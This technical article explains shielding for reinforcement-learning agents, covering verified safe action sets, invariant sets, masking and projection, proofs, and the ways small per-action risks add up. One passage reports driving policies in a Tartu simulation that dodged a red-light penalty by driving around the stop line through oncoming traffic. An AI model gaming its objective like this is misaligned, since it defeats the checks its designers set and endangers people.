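# Restricting a reinforcement learner to verified safe actions: guarantees, fallback actions and combining safe sets for several hazards

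## How a learner is restricted to verified safe actions

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Early in training, many of its choices are close to random, and even a well-trained agent can do something disastrous in a situation it has rarely or never met. Where a mistake could injure someone, engineers can add a separate procedure that works out which actions are safe and lets the agent choose only among those. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) called this procedure a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, taking the idea from earlier work on enforcing safety rules in running systems. Control engineers use terms such as "safety filter" and "run time assurance" for much the same thing. Shields are still uncommon in practice, partly because building one requires a model of the environment and some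 expertise in formal methods (*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has four parts. The state contains the information that affects what happens next, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. The action is what the agent chooses, such as the car's acceleration. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward is a number the agent receives after every step, such as 1 for arriving and a small deduction for each second on the way.

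A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent picks an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over a whole run, averaged over all the ways the run might go. (Many algorithms also count later rewards for less than earlier ones.)

### Why a collision penalty gives no guarantee

Subtracting points for crashes is an unreliable way to teach a car not to crash, because the result depends on the size of the penalty and designers often choose it badly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines nine published reward functions for driving. Seven of them give a higher total to a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes than to a car that stays parked. The paper also computes the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. For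 all nine functions, that rate is no lower than the crash rate of legally drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers, though one of the functions was written for a racing game.

A penalty large enough to discourage rare accidents makes it hard to learn from samples, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) explain in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Suppose that an overtaking manoeuvre normally earns between −1 and 1, but ends in an accident with probability p, for a reward of −r. The accident changes the average by only −pr, so r must be well above 1/p to outweigh the other rewards. If one manoeuvre in a million ends in an accident, the penalty must exceed a million. The variance of the return grows with pr², so it also exceeds a million, which makes the learner's estimates of how to change the policy noisy. A batch of ten thousand manoeuvres will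 usually contain no accident, and in the rare batch that contains one, the penalty will dominate the estimate.

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) trained agents on five control problems, including one in which a car follows another, with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 for a safety violation. Higher penalties improved safety but did not guarantee it. A penalty can also make an agent too cautious. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) studied left turns with a reward of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 5 for a collision, and the car stayed at its starting point.

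A learner can also exploit loopholes in a penalty. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line spanned only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations they inspected, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane.

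Penalties may still work well on average. Sisask and colleagues took their method from Gigaflow, an earlier system whose developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. That rate is impressive, but nothing in the training rules out a crash in a situation that the simulator never produced. Penalties also have the advantage that the designer needs no explicit model of the environment, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A safety guarantee requires such a model.

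### What a verifier has to check

A verifier is a procedure that uses such a model to certify actions as safe in a given state. Krasowski and colleagues write it as a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the verifier can certify action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. The safe action set in state s consists of all actions for which φ(s, a) = 1. The verifier must never certify an unsafe action, but it may reject a safe one because the proof was too hard or the model too conservative.

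An action can be unsafe even if it does not cause a crash at the next step, because it may make a later crash unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 4 m/s², needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m to stop. If the car is 12 m from a wall, it will not crash in the next half second whatever the driver does, but even with the brakes fully on from that moment, it will hit the wall at 2 m/s.

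The verifier therefore has to check whether the car will still be able to stop after the action. Suppose the car chooses one of four accelerations every half second. The table shows the arithmetic for a car that starts the half second at 10 m/s.

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Distance covered in 0.5 s (m) | Speed afterwards (m/s) | Stopping distance from there (m) | Certified if the wall is at least this far away (m) |
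|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 5.25 | 11 | 15.13 | 20.38 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 10 | 12.50 | 17.50 |
| −2 | 4.75 | 9 | 10.13 | 14.88 |
| −4 | 4.50 | 8 | 8.00 | 12.50 |

With the wall 20 m away, the safe action set is {−4, −2, 0}. It shrinks to {−4} at 14 m and is empty at 12 m. At 14 m, a verifier that checked only the next half second would still pass all four actions.

The table is based on the set of states in which the stopping distance v²/8 is no more than the distance d to the wall, or v² ≤ 8d. Full braking over x metres lowers v² by 8x and d by x, so the inequality still holds afterwards. This makes the set a controlled invariant set, which means that from every state in it, some action is sure to keep the system inside it. Since the set contains no crashes, a car that starts inside it and always takes such an action never crashes. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for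 Safety-Critical Systems*, derive the same set for a vehicle with a different maximum thrust and note that it is the largest possible one, because a collision is inevitable from any state outside it. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, treat invariance as the central notion of safety because meeting the constraints now does not ensure that a system can meet them later.

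The idea also applies outside driving. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank whose inlet valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Water may flow in at up to 2 litres a second while none flows out. Their shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, so that the tank cannot overflow before the valve can be closed.

The invariant set for one car and one wall can be found with a line of algebra, but realistic systems need much more computation. A standard method evaluates every point on a grid over the state space, and Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hobbs and colleagues describe verifiers that avoid computing a set in advance. These simulate a backup manoeuvre at run time, such as braking to a standstill, and certify a state if the manoeuvre ends somewhere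 safe without breaking a constraint on the way.

Either way, the certificate depends on the accuracy of the model. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the stopping distance from 10 m/s is 16.7 m and the table above is wrong. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require the model to cover everything relevant that the real system can do, including the effects of anything the designer does not know. This can be too strict when other people are on the road, since somebody can always drive into a stationary car. They write that in practice designers often settle for a weaker goal, which excludes unavoidable collisions caused by others.

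### Masking, replacement and projection

The shield has to restrict the policy to the safe action set. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* sorts the methods for doing this into masking, replacement and projection. For example, when the car is moving at 10 m/s and the wall is 20 m away, the safe action set is {−4, −2, 0}. Suppose the policy chooses +2 with probability 0.6, 0 with probability 0.2, and the braking actions −2 and −4 with probability 0.1 each.

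Masking removes the uncertified actions before the policy chooses. Here the shield removes +2 and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.4. The car then keeps its speed with probability 0.5, brakes moderately with probability 0.25 and brakes hard with probability 0.25. If the network produces a score for each action instead of a probability, the agent takes the certified action with the highest score. Masking suits short lists of actions, because the verifier must check every action at every step.

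Replacement lets the policy choose any action, and the shield overrides the choice if it is unsafe. If the policy picks an unsafe +2, for example, the shield might execute a random safe action or a fixed emergency response such as −4. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest a gentler version, in which the agent ranks the actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. A fixed response helps when time is short, because the verifier needs to check only the action the policy proposed.

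Projection also acts after the choice, but executes the certified action closest to the policy's proposal. It is best suited to continuous actions. If the car can take any acceleration between −4 and +2 m/s², the largest one that still leaves room to stop is just under 1.75 m/s², and the shield executes that in place of 2. Designers often define the safe set with a barrier function of the state, which is non-negative on the safe set and whose rate of fall is limited so that the system cannot leave the set. For the car, 8d − v² works. Its value is 60 at the start of the half-second step, and an acceleration of about 1.75 m/s² reduces it to zero by the end. If the designer allows the function to lose at most half its value per step, the nearest permitted action is light braking of about 0.93 m/s², so the car starts to slow down earlier.

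*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a definition that fits all three. In this definition, a shield assigns each state a set of allowed actions, and a shielded policy always acts within that set. If the original policy is deterministic, the shield changes its choice only when that choice is outside the set.

### The left turn

Bouton and colleagues combine these pieces in a small traffic scene, which serves as the running example from here on. A self-driving car has to turn left at a junction without traffic lights. One other car comes from the left or the right and either turns or goes straight on. One pedestrian may use any of three crossings, at a speed that varies randomly around 1 m/s. The other car gives way to the pedestrian, so the two hazards affect each other. The self-driving car follows a fixed path and chooses only its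 acceleration, which can be −4, −2, 0 or +2 m/s².

Because other road users behave partly at random, the verifier computes the probability that the car will complete the turn without a collision after each action in each state, assuming it then follows the safest possible policy. It certifies the action if this probability exceeds a threshold, here 0.9999. Masking restricts the learner to certified actions, so its reward only needs to encourage getting across quickly. The car had no collisions in 10,000 simulated runs with both hazards present.

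To run the computation, Bouton and colleagues divided positions and speeds into a grid, with 204 states for the self-driving car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian. The self-driving car and the pedestrian have 204 × 145, or about 30,000, combined states, and the two cars have about 162,000. All three together have more than 23 million, so the researchers solved the two smaller problems separately and let the self-driving car choose among the actions in both safe sets. If there were none, it braked hard.

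This design raises three questions, one of which is whether the trained policy inherits the verifier's guarantee. Bouton and colleagues write that it does, but the figure of 0.9999 applies to a single action and assumes that the car drives as safely as possible afterwards. The trained policy instead chooses again at the next step from the actions the verifier allows, usually favoring speed.

Another question is what the car should do when no action is certified. Bouton and colleagues assumed that hard braking is always safe in their scenario. Hard braking is the best action available to the car 12 m from the wall, but it still ends in a collision. For a car already halfway across another vehicle's lane, stopping may be the worst thing to do.

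When there are several hazards, working out the safe actions for each one separately and keeping only those on every list can fail. For example, a car may have to brake to avoid a pedestrian but accelerate to avoid another car, so no action is on both lists. Even when an action is on both lists, taking it may lead to the same conflict a second later.

A proof can establish what follows for every run if the model is right, but it cannot show that the model is right. Simulations show how a trained network behaves, how often it runs out of certified actions and how much the caution slows it down, but only in traffic that a programmer wrote. The main test of the proofs' assumptions is the record of deployed cars and aircraft, because these have to cope with worn brakes, missed detections and people who do not behave as the model assumes.

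## Proofs that safety carries over when no failure is tolerated

If every certified action is guaranteed to keep the system inside a controlled invariant set, then any policy that takes only certified actions is safe, however badly it was trained. The proof is a few lines long, and most of the difficulty is in its assumptions.

### The induction

Let C be a controlled invariant set that contains no failure states. For each state s in C, let the safe action set A(s) be the set of actions after which every possible next state lies in C. A(s) is never empty, because controlled invariance means that such an action exists at every state in C.

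Suppose that a run starts in C and that the agent always picks from the safe action set A(s), where s is the current state. If s is in C, every state the chosen action can lead to is also in C. By induction, every state in the run is in C, so the run contains no failure.

The policy only has to pick from the list for the proof to hold. It can be a good network, a coin flip or a program written to cause a crash. It can also change after every step, so the guarantee holds during training. The proof depends on which next states are possible, not on their probabilities.

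In the earlier example of the car and the wall, C is the set of states in which v² ≤ 8d. Suppose the car's policy always takes the highest acceleration the shield permits.

| Time (s) | Distance to wall (m) | Speed (m/s) | v² | 8d | Highest certified acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 20.00 | 10 | 100 | 160 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 15.00 | 10 | 100 | 120 | −2 |
| 1.0 | 10.25 | 9 | 81 | 82 | −4 |
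| 1.5 | 6.25 | 7 | 49 | 50 | −4 |
| 2.0 | 3.25 | 5 | 25 | 26 | −4 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 3 | 9 | 10 | −4 |
| 3.0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −4 |

The car stops 12.5 cm from the wall. Without the shield, the same policy would choose +2 every time and hit the wall after 1.7 seconds at 13.4 m/s. The guarantee therefore applies to the policy combined with its shield, even if the network alone is unsafe.

A policy trained with a shield may still propose unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to train a policy when the shield replaces its unsafe choices. The designer can penalise the unsafe choice, which discourages it but does not guarantee that the final policy never makes it. Alternatively, the designer can credit the unsafe choice with the reward from the replacement action, in which case training does not discourage it. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. How much a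 particular network depends on its shield has to be measured by experiment.

### Versions of the proof

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) states the result in this general form, as a proposition about every strategy that acts within the shield. Krasowski and colleagues word their version more weakly. They say that from a certified starting state, some sequence of certified actions keeps the system safe until the end of the episode. On its own, this would allow an agent to run out of certified actions before the episode ends. Their definition of certification rules this out, because every state that a certified action can lead to must also have a certified action.

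These proofs exempt the last state of a finite episode, which only has to be safe itself. If half a second of the episode remains, the verifier could therefore let a car 5.1 m from a wall continue at 10 m/s. The simulated episode would end 0.1 m before the wall, but a real car would go on to hit it. An experiment in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how much the length of the lookahead can matter. The agent chose between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other risky but more rewarding. When the shield had a 75-step lookahead, the agent took the risky road and failed in 40% of its runs. With a 100-step lookahead, it took the safe road and had no failures.

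Alshiekh and colleagues avoid a fixed horizon by treating safety as a game. In each round the environment picks an observation, then the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the run ever breaks the safety rule. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing whatever the environment does, so it is a controlled invariant set. The shield allows every action that is guaranteed to keep the agent in this region. A game state can record recent history, so the method can handle the three-second rule for the water tank's valve. The game for the tank has 602 states, most of them winning.

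They prove that such a shield is correct, meaning that it always allows at least one action and that the run can break the rule only after the environment does something the model excludes. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. For any action it blocks, they construct an environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, in which taking the action creates some chance of a violation whatever the agent does later. A shield that allowed the action could not keep its guarantee in that environment.

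The agent wins the game if the environment departs from the model. This is reasonable for a proof, since no shield can guarantee safety under behaviour its designer ruled out, but it leaves the system unprotected when such behaviour occurs. For example, if a faulty valve lets 3 litres a second into the water tank instead of 2, opening it at 93 litres, as the shield allows, makes the tank overflow.

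### When the model fails during a run

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, add a check for this. They start from a controller that lists permitted choices without picking one, such as "brake at any time, or accelerate if the gap is large enough", and from differential equations that describe the motion. A person then uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that no sequence of permitted choices leads to a crash. The proof again uses an invariant, but it works with real numbers and continuous time and needs no grid.

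The software derives two formulas from the proof to evaluate at run time. One determines whether the verified controller permits a given action, and the other determines whether the last observed movement fits the equations. While the movements fit, the learner chooses among the permitted actions, and Fulton and Platzer prove that every state it reaches is safe. After a movement that does not fit, the learner may choose any action.

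They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another and can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. After 100,000 training steps, they started the trained policies from 12,848 different states. The policy trained under the restriction never crashed, while the one trained without it crashed from 10,492 of them. But the restricted policy followed the leading car properly from only 473 states and lost track of it from the other 12,375. As the induction predicts, its safety did not depend on its skill. When they shifted the car's relative position at random in 5% of steps, which the model did not allow for, the restricted policy crashed from 5 starting states.

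Lifting every restriction when the model fails is debatable. The argument for it is that the list of permitted actions is no longer justified. But if a car's brakes turn out weaker than expected, hard braking is still a better guess than the action a half-trained policy would select. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner for returning to states where the model fits. This reduced crashes from 41 to 34 at a disturbance level of 50%, the highest they tried.

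*Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018), a review of work on cars, drones and other computer-controlled machines, describes a more cautious approach. The system starts with several candidate models, discards any that an observation contradicts, and allows only actions that are safe under all the rest. For example, a car might start with one model in which it can brake at 4 m/s² and another, for a wet road, in which it can brake at only 3 m/s². It allows for the longer stopping distance until a hard stop shows which model is right. The guarantee holds as long as one of the candidates is accurate, so the designer has to include an accurate model from the start.

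### What the proof assumes

The safety proof requires the run to start inside the controlled invariant set. A car that is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s when the shield switches on is already outside that set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that from any state outside the largest such set, no fixed policy can be certain of avoiding failure. A car can also end up outside the set during a journey. If a child steps out from behind a parked van and the model did not include hidden pedestrians, the set changes and the car may no longer be in it.

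The model must include everything that can happen next. Suppose the road is wet and the car in the table can brake at only 3 m/s². After one second it is 10.25 m from the wall at 9 m/s and needs 13.5 m to stop. It brakes as hard as it can but still hits the wall at 4.4 m/s, although the verifier certified every action.

The usual remedy is to allow for a range of behaviour. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer add an unknown disturbance to the car's acceleration, up to some maximum D. If the car brakes at B and reconsiders every T seconds, it may choose acceleration a at speed v only if the distance to the obstacle exceeds

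vT + (a + D)T²/2 + (v + (a + D)T)² / (2(B − D)).

The first two terms give the distance the car covers before it can react, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop. At 10 m/s with T = 0.5 s and B = 4 m/s², accelerating at 2 m/s² requires 20.4 m with no disturbance and 27.4 m if D is 1 m/s².

Fulton and Platzer do not think a model can safely leave out unlikely disturbances, such as those with a probability of 5%, because they may well occur over a long drive. A disturbance with a 5% chance of occurring at each step has a 99.4% chance of occurring at least once in a hundred steps. The model can be crude in other respects. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it can have finitely many states even if the real system has infinitely many.

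The verifier also needs an accurate measurement of the current state. If the sensor measures 15 m to the wall when the true distance is 14.5 m, the verifier lets a car at 10 m/s brake at 2 m/s², which requires 14.88 m. Half a second later the car can no longer stop in time, and it hits the wall at 1.7 m/s. When the designer knows a bound on the error, such as half a metre, the verifier can subtract it from every reading. Krasowski and colleagues assume a bound of this kind. But a camera that misses a pedestrian altogether makes an error with no useful bound. Fulton and Platzer described the formal specification of correct perception as an open problem in 2018, so a proof about the controller has to assume that the perception system's output is correct.

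Many verifiers divide distances and speeds into a grid, and the rounding has the same effect as an inaccurate sensor. With cells one metre wide, a verifier might treat every distance between 14.5 and 15.5 m as 15 m. A car 14.6 m away would then be allowed to brake gently and would hit the wall at 1.5 m/s. For the proof to hold, the verifier must certify an action in a cell only if it is safe from every point of that cell, and must consider every cell the car could reach. A coarse grid therefore makes the car brake earlier than necessary, and using a finer one to reduce this takes more computing.

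A verifier that checks only at discrete time steps can also miss failures. At 10 m/s, a car moves 5 m in half a second, so it could be 2 m short of a pedestrian at one check and 3 m past at the next, and neither check would detect the collision. Fulton and Platzer's proofs avoid this because they cover every moment between decisions.

Finally, the action has to take effect on time. When the car is 10.25 m from the wall at 9 m/s, it must brake fully at once. If the command arrives a tenth of a second late and the car coasts until then, it travels 0.9 m and hits the wall at about 2.5 m/s. A designer who knows the longest possible delay can have the verifier check the state the car will be in when the command arrives. The delay has to include the time the verifier takes.

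### Shields for uncertain models

The proof uses only the list of possible next states, so an engineer who knows that list can rule out failure without knowing their probabilities. The probabilities matter when no policy is free of risk and the designer tolerates a small chance of failure. Several 2026 papers show how to build shields for that case without knowing the probabilities exactly.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. They prove that every policy their shield admits keeps the chance of failure below a limit, even if every probability takes its worst value within its range. They also prove that, when the underlying calculation is exact, the best policy the shield admits earns as much reward as any policy that respects the limit for the whole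 range. They estimate the ranges from repeated trials of each action, so the guarantee holds with the same confidence as the ranges, which was 95% in their experiments.

No number of trials can show that a transition is impossible, so samples alone cannot support a guarantee that tolerates no failure. If 10,000 trials of an action produce no crash, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a crash still extends to about 0.04%. The designer must either know which transitions are possible or assume that none of them is rarer than some minimum. If the minimum is 1%, a possible transition has at most about a 0.004% chance of never appearing in a thousand trials. But the minimum is an assumption about rare events, which are the hardest to learn about.

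Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their robust shields with simpler ones built by treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. In tests on a media-streaming task, a grid world and a version of Pacman, the simpler shields often exceeded the permitted failure rate when samples were few, while the robust shields stayed within it. With too few samples, the robust method could not produce a shield for one version of Pacman. Each safety measurement used only 15 runs, repeated for three random seeds, so the theorem is much stronger evidence for the robust shields than these tests are.

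A related method works when the agent cannot experiment and has only a fixed set of past records. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) compute a shield from such records, provided that the designer knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The shield accounts only for the risk from the current state onwards, not the risk already taken, so it does not by itself cap the risk of a whole run.

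*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* learns the probabilities during training, again with a known list of possible transitions. Because a cautious shield can block the actions that would reveal that it is too cautious, the agent takes a random action in 5% of steps, including actions the shield forbids. This breaks the premise of the induction, and failures did occur during training. Cautious estimates also did not always produce a safer final policy. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, the agent found a mediocre route early on, and the shield kept it on that route because there was too little data on the alternatives.

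### Whether the restriction costs reward

Oh and colleagues prove that an agent with a perfect shield can earn as much reward as the best safe policy, even though the shield takes options away. They call a shield perfect if it uses the largest controlled invariant set and never changes a safe action.

Their proof treats the shield as part of the environment. To the learner, pressing the accelerator 14 m from the wall has the effect of braking. The modified environment is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so a learning algorithm guaranteed to converge on such processes will also converge here, under the usual conditions on exploration and step sizes. Alshiekh and colleagues had already made this argument in 2017, with the added condition that the rule for replacing unsafe actions must stay the same over time, since otherwise the environment would change while the agent learned.

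What Oh and colleagues add is a proof about the quality of the result. Write φ(s, a) for the action the shield executes when the policy proposes a, and γ for the factor, below 1, by which each later step's reward counts for less. The highest expected return V(s) that the agent can earn from state s in the modified environment satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E V(s′) ],

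where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a) and E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. Every safe action maps to itself and every unsafe action maps to a safe one, so φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe actions. The maximum is therefore the same as if the agent had only the safe actions to begin with, and the equation becomes the one for the best safe policy. Because γ is less than 1, the equation has only one solution and the two values are equal. If training comes within some margin of the optimum in the modified environment, the policy and shield together come within the same margin of the best safe policy.

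The theorem compares only safe policies, and an unsafe one may still earn more. It also gives no figure for how long training takes. Its most demanding assumption is the perfect shield, which conflicts with the caution the safety proof requires. A verifier that allows for a wet road also blocks actions that are safe on a dry one, which may reduce the agent's reward.

Oh and colleagues tested the theory on two tasks with a simulated wheeled robot, whose observations had 40 and 72 dimensions. Exact methods for computing the safe set become impractical at about six dimensions, so they trained a neural network to estimate it. A shield that relied on this estimate allowed some violations, but fewer than training without a shield. Before each action, another shield simulated a learned fallback policy for up to 100 steps and accepted the action only if the robot could come to a stop. It had no violations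 in five training runs per task. Policies trained with it earned as much reward as those trained without a shield on one task and more on the other, where the reward for speed led unshielded robots to hit the walls. Using a simulated robot makes this approach easier, because the shield can test each manoeuvre with the robot's exact dynamics.

### Extending the guarantee to general AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes seeking such guarantees for AI systems in general. Developers would supply a model of how the system's actions affect the world and a formal specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a proof, which others could check, that the system meets the specification according to the model. The main objection is that nobody knows how to write such a model or specification for a system that acts through people.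 Both fit on one line for the car and the wall, but an assistant that writes software or gives medical advice can cause harm in ways that no existing model covers. Supporters reply that the guarantees can be probabilistic and that the work can begin with narrower uses, such as managing an electricity grid. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded research in this direction under the name Safeguarded AI. Researchers currently learn shields from data for far smaller problems, such as those in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding*, which have between 202 and 2,000 states.

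## Why a risk limit on each action does not limit total risk

The induction for zero tolerated risk works because a run of only risk-free actions is risk-free. But small risks add up over a run, so limiting the risk of each action does not give the trained policy the guarantee that Bouton and colleagues claim.

### The threshold rule

Bouton and colleagues write the car's task as a logical formula: the car must not collide with anything before it reaches its goal, a point 20 m from the junction. If P(s, a) is the highest achievable probability of meeting this requirement after action a in state s, the safe action set is

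A(s) = {a : P(s, a) > 0.9999}.

The verifier computes P by value iteration, which improves an estimate in repeated rounds. It starts with P₀ = 1 in goal states and 0 everywhere else, and then calculates

Pₖ₊₁(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Pₖ(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Collision states keep the value 0. After k rounds, the estimate is the highest probability of reaching the goal within k steps. The verifier stops when the numbers settle.

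Suppose a car is stopped at a busy junction. If it goes now, it gets across with probability 0.9995 and otherwise crashes. If it waits, there is an even chance that the road will be clear at the next step, and crossing a clear road is safe. The value of going is 0.9995 from the first round. The value of waiting is 0 after one round, then 0.99975, 0.999875 and 0.9999375, and it approaches 1. With a threshold of 0.9999, the verifier blocks going and certifies waiting. If it had stopped after three rounds, it would have blocked both, so stopping early errs on the side of caution. Interpolation, however, can make a value too high, because the verifier scores a position between grid points with a weighted average of the values at the surrounding points. Bouton and colleagues suggest raising the threshold to compensate.

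Waiting has a value close to 1 only if the car keeps waiting until the road is clear. The maximum in the formula builds this assumption into every later step.

### How small risks add up

A trained policy may choose less carefully. In a made-up example, an agent has two actions. Leaving takes it safely to the goal. Staying causes a crash with probability 0.00005 and otherwise returns the agent to the same state. P is 0.99995 for staying, because the agent could leave at the next step. That is above the threshold, so the verifier certifies staying, and it does so every time because the agent is in the same state. An agent that stays 10,000 times crashes with probability 1 − 0.99995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. For 100,000 times, the probability is above 99%. A learner would behave like this if staying earned a small reward.

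A little bookkeeping shows what the threshold does limit. Let R(s) be the lowest achievable probability of failure from state s, and R(s, a) the lowest achievable after taking action a there. The difference R(s, a) − R(s) is the extra risk of the action, which is zero for the safest one. Since R(s, a) is the average of R over the possible next states, most of the terms cancel when the extra risks are added up along a run that starts in s₀ and eventually ends:

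probability of failure = R(s₀) + expected sum of the extra risks.

The threshold rule keeps each action's extra risk below 0.0001 but does not limit how many times the policy takes such a risk. With a threshold of exactly 1, every certified action would have zero extra risk, restoring the guarantee from the previous section.

The left turn is short, which limits how much the risk can add up. With one other car and no pedestrian, the trained policy needed 22.44 steps on average. Each step adds less than 0.0001 to the collision probability, so, apart from errors due to the grid, the analysis supports a probability of at most 0.22% per turn, compared with the claimed 0.01%. The true rate may be far lower than either, since the car had no collisions in 10,000 simulated runs. But over 10,000 real turns, a rate of 0.22% would mean about 22 collisions, while the claimed rate would mean one.

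The learner also has little reason to avoid the risks that the threshold permits. If an action saves time at a collision risk of 0.00009, a collision penalty of 1 lowers its expected return by only 0.00009. Bouton and colleagues write that the restricted agent never receives the collision penalty and so learns only to arrive sooner, although it would receive the penalty in the rare run that ended in a collision.

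### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, developed a similar method independently. Their delta-shield compares each action with the safest one available and allows it if

δ · R(s, a) ≤ R(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 1, the agent may take only the safest actions. If δ is 0.5, it may take any action that at most doubles the lowest achievable risk, and if δ is 0, it may do anything. Unlike a fixed threshold, this rule always leaves the agent at least one action. It also has an awkward consequence: where a risk-free action exists, R(s) is zero, so any δ above 0 blocks all risk.

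Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still make failure very likely. They mention a stricter rule that would allow an action only if the risk stayed below a limit even with the worst choices afterwards. This would give a guarantee, but it might leave the agent with too few actions, or none.

Their shield was still useful in practice. They trained agents on 300 games of Pac-Man, with and without a shield that looked ten steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze with three ghosts, it raised the share only from 1% to 7%, and with four ghosts the agent never won, with or without the shield. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the agent.

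*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives a three-step counterexample to delta-shields. At each of the first two steps, the agent can take a gamble that fails with probability 0.1, or skip it. The third step fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. Suppose the limit on the total probability of failure is 0.2. An agent that takes only one gamble fails with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is within the limit, but an agent that takes both fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is above it.

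At both of the first two steps, the lowest achievable risk is 0.1 and the lowest risk after gambling is 0.19, so a delta-shield treats the two gambles alike. If δ is 0.52 or less, it allows both, and the total risk can exceed the limit. If δ is 0.53 or more, it blocks both, even though the agent could take one and stay within the limit. The threshold rule of Bouton and colleagues also fails here. With a threshold of 0.8, it certifies both gambles because each leaves an achievable safety probability of 0.81, but an agent that takes both stays safe with a probability of only 0.729.

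A shield that allows exactly one gamble needs memory, because the agent may gamble at the second step only if it did not gamble at the first.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Even a shield with memory cannot always have both of the properties that Heck and colleagues say a shield should ideally have. A shield is safe if every policy, once shielded, fails with a probability no higher than the limit. It is permissive if it never interferes with a policy that already respects the limit. When the limit is zero, the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues have both properties. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with five states in which no shield has both.

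The proof uses an example in which the environment sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side, the agent can choose a safe action or one that is certain to fail. The risk limit is 0.5.

A policy that chooses failure on both sides fails with probability 1, so a safe shield must block it on at least one side. Suppose the shield blocks it on the left. A second policy chooses failure on the left and safety on the right. It fails with probability 0.5, which is within the limit, so a permissive shield must not block it. But once the agent has gone left, both policies have the same history and propose the same action. The shield must treat them the same way, so it blocks the second policy too. The same argument applies if the shield blocks failure on the right. Heck and colleagues cover limits other than 0.5 by adding an extra chance event before the fork.

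The limit applies to the average over all possible runs, but the shield observes only one. To enforce the limit, it would need information about what the agent would have done on the other branch. The theorem does not rule out checking a finished policy, since a verifier that can inspect the whole policy can calculate its total risk directly. But this loses one of the main advantages of shielding, that the guarantee holds for any policy, including one that is still learning.

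### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues construct three kinds of shield that meet a weaker requirement. The shields differ in how they account for the branches that the current run did not take.

An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on those branches. It keeps a running total of the extra risks, each multiplied by the probability of having reached that point, and blocks any choice that would take the total above an allowance, which is the limit minus R(s₀). In the example with two gambles, the allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first gamble adds 0.09 and the second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks the second. An optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that respects the limit, but it is not safe. At the fork, choosing failure on either side adds 0.5, which is exactly the allowance. Each run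 takes only one side, so the shield never blocks the reckless policy, which fails every time.

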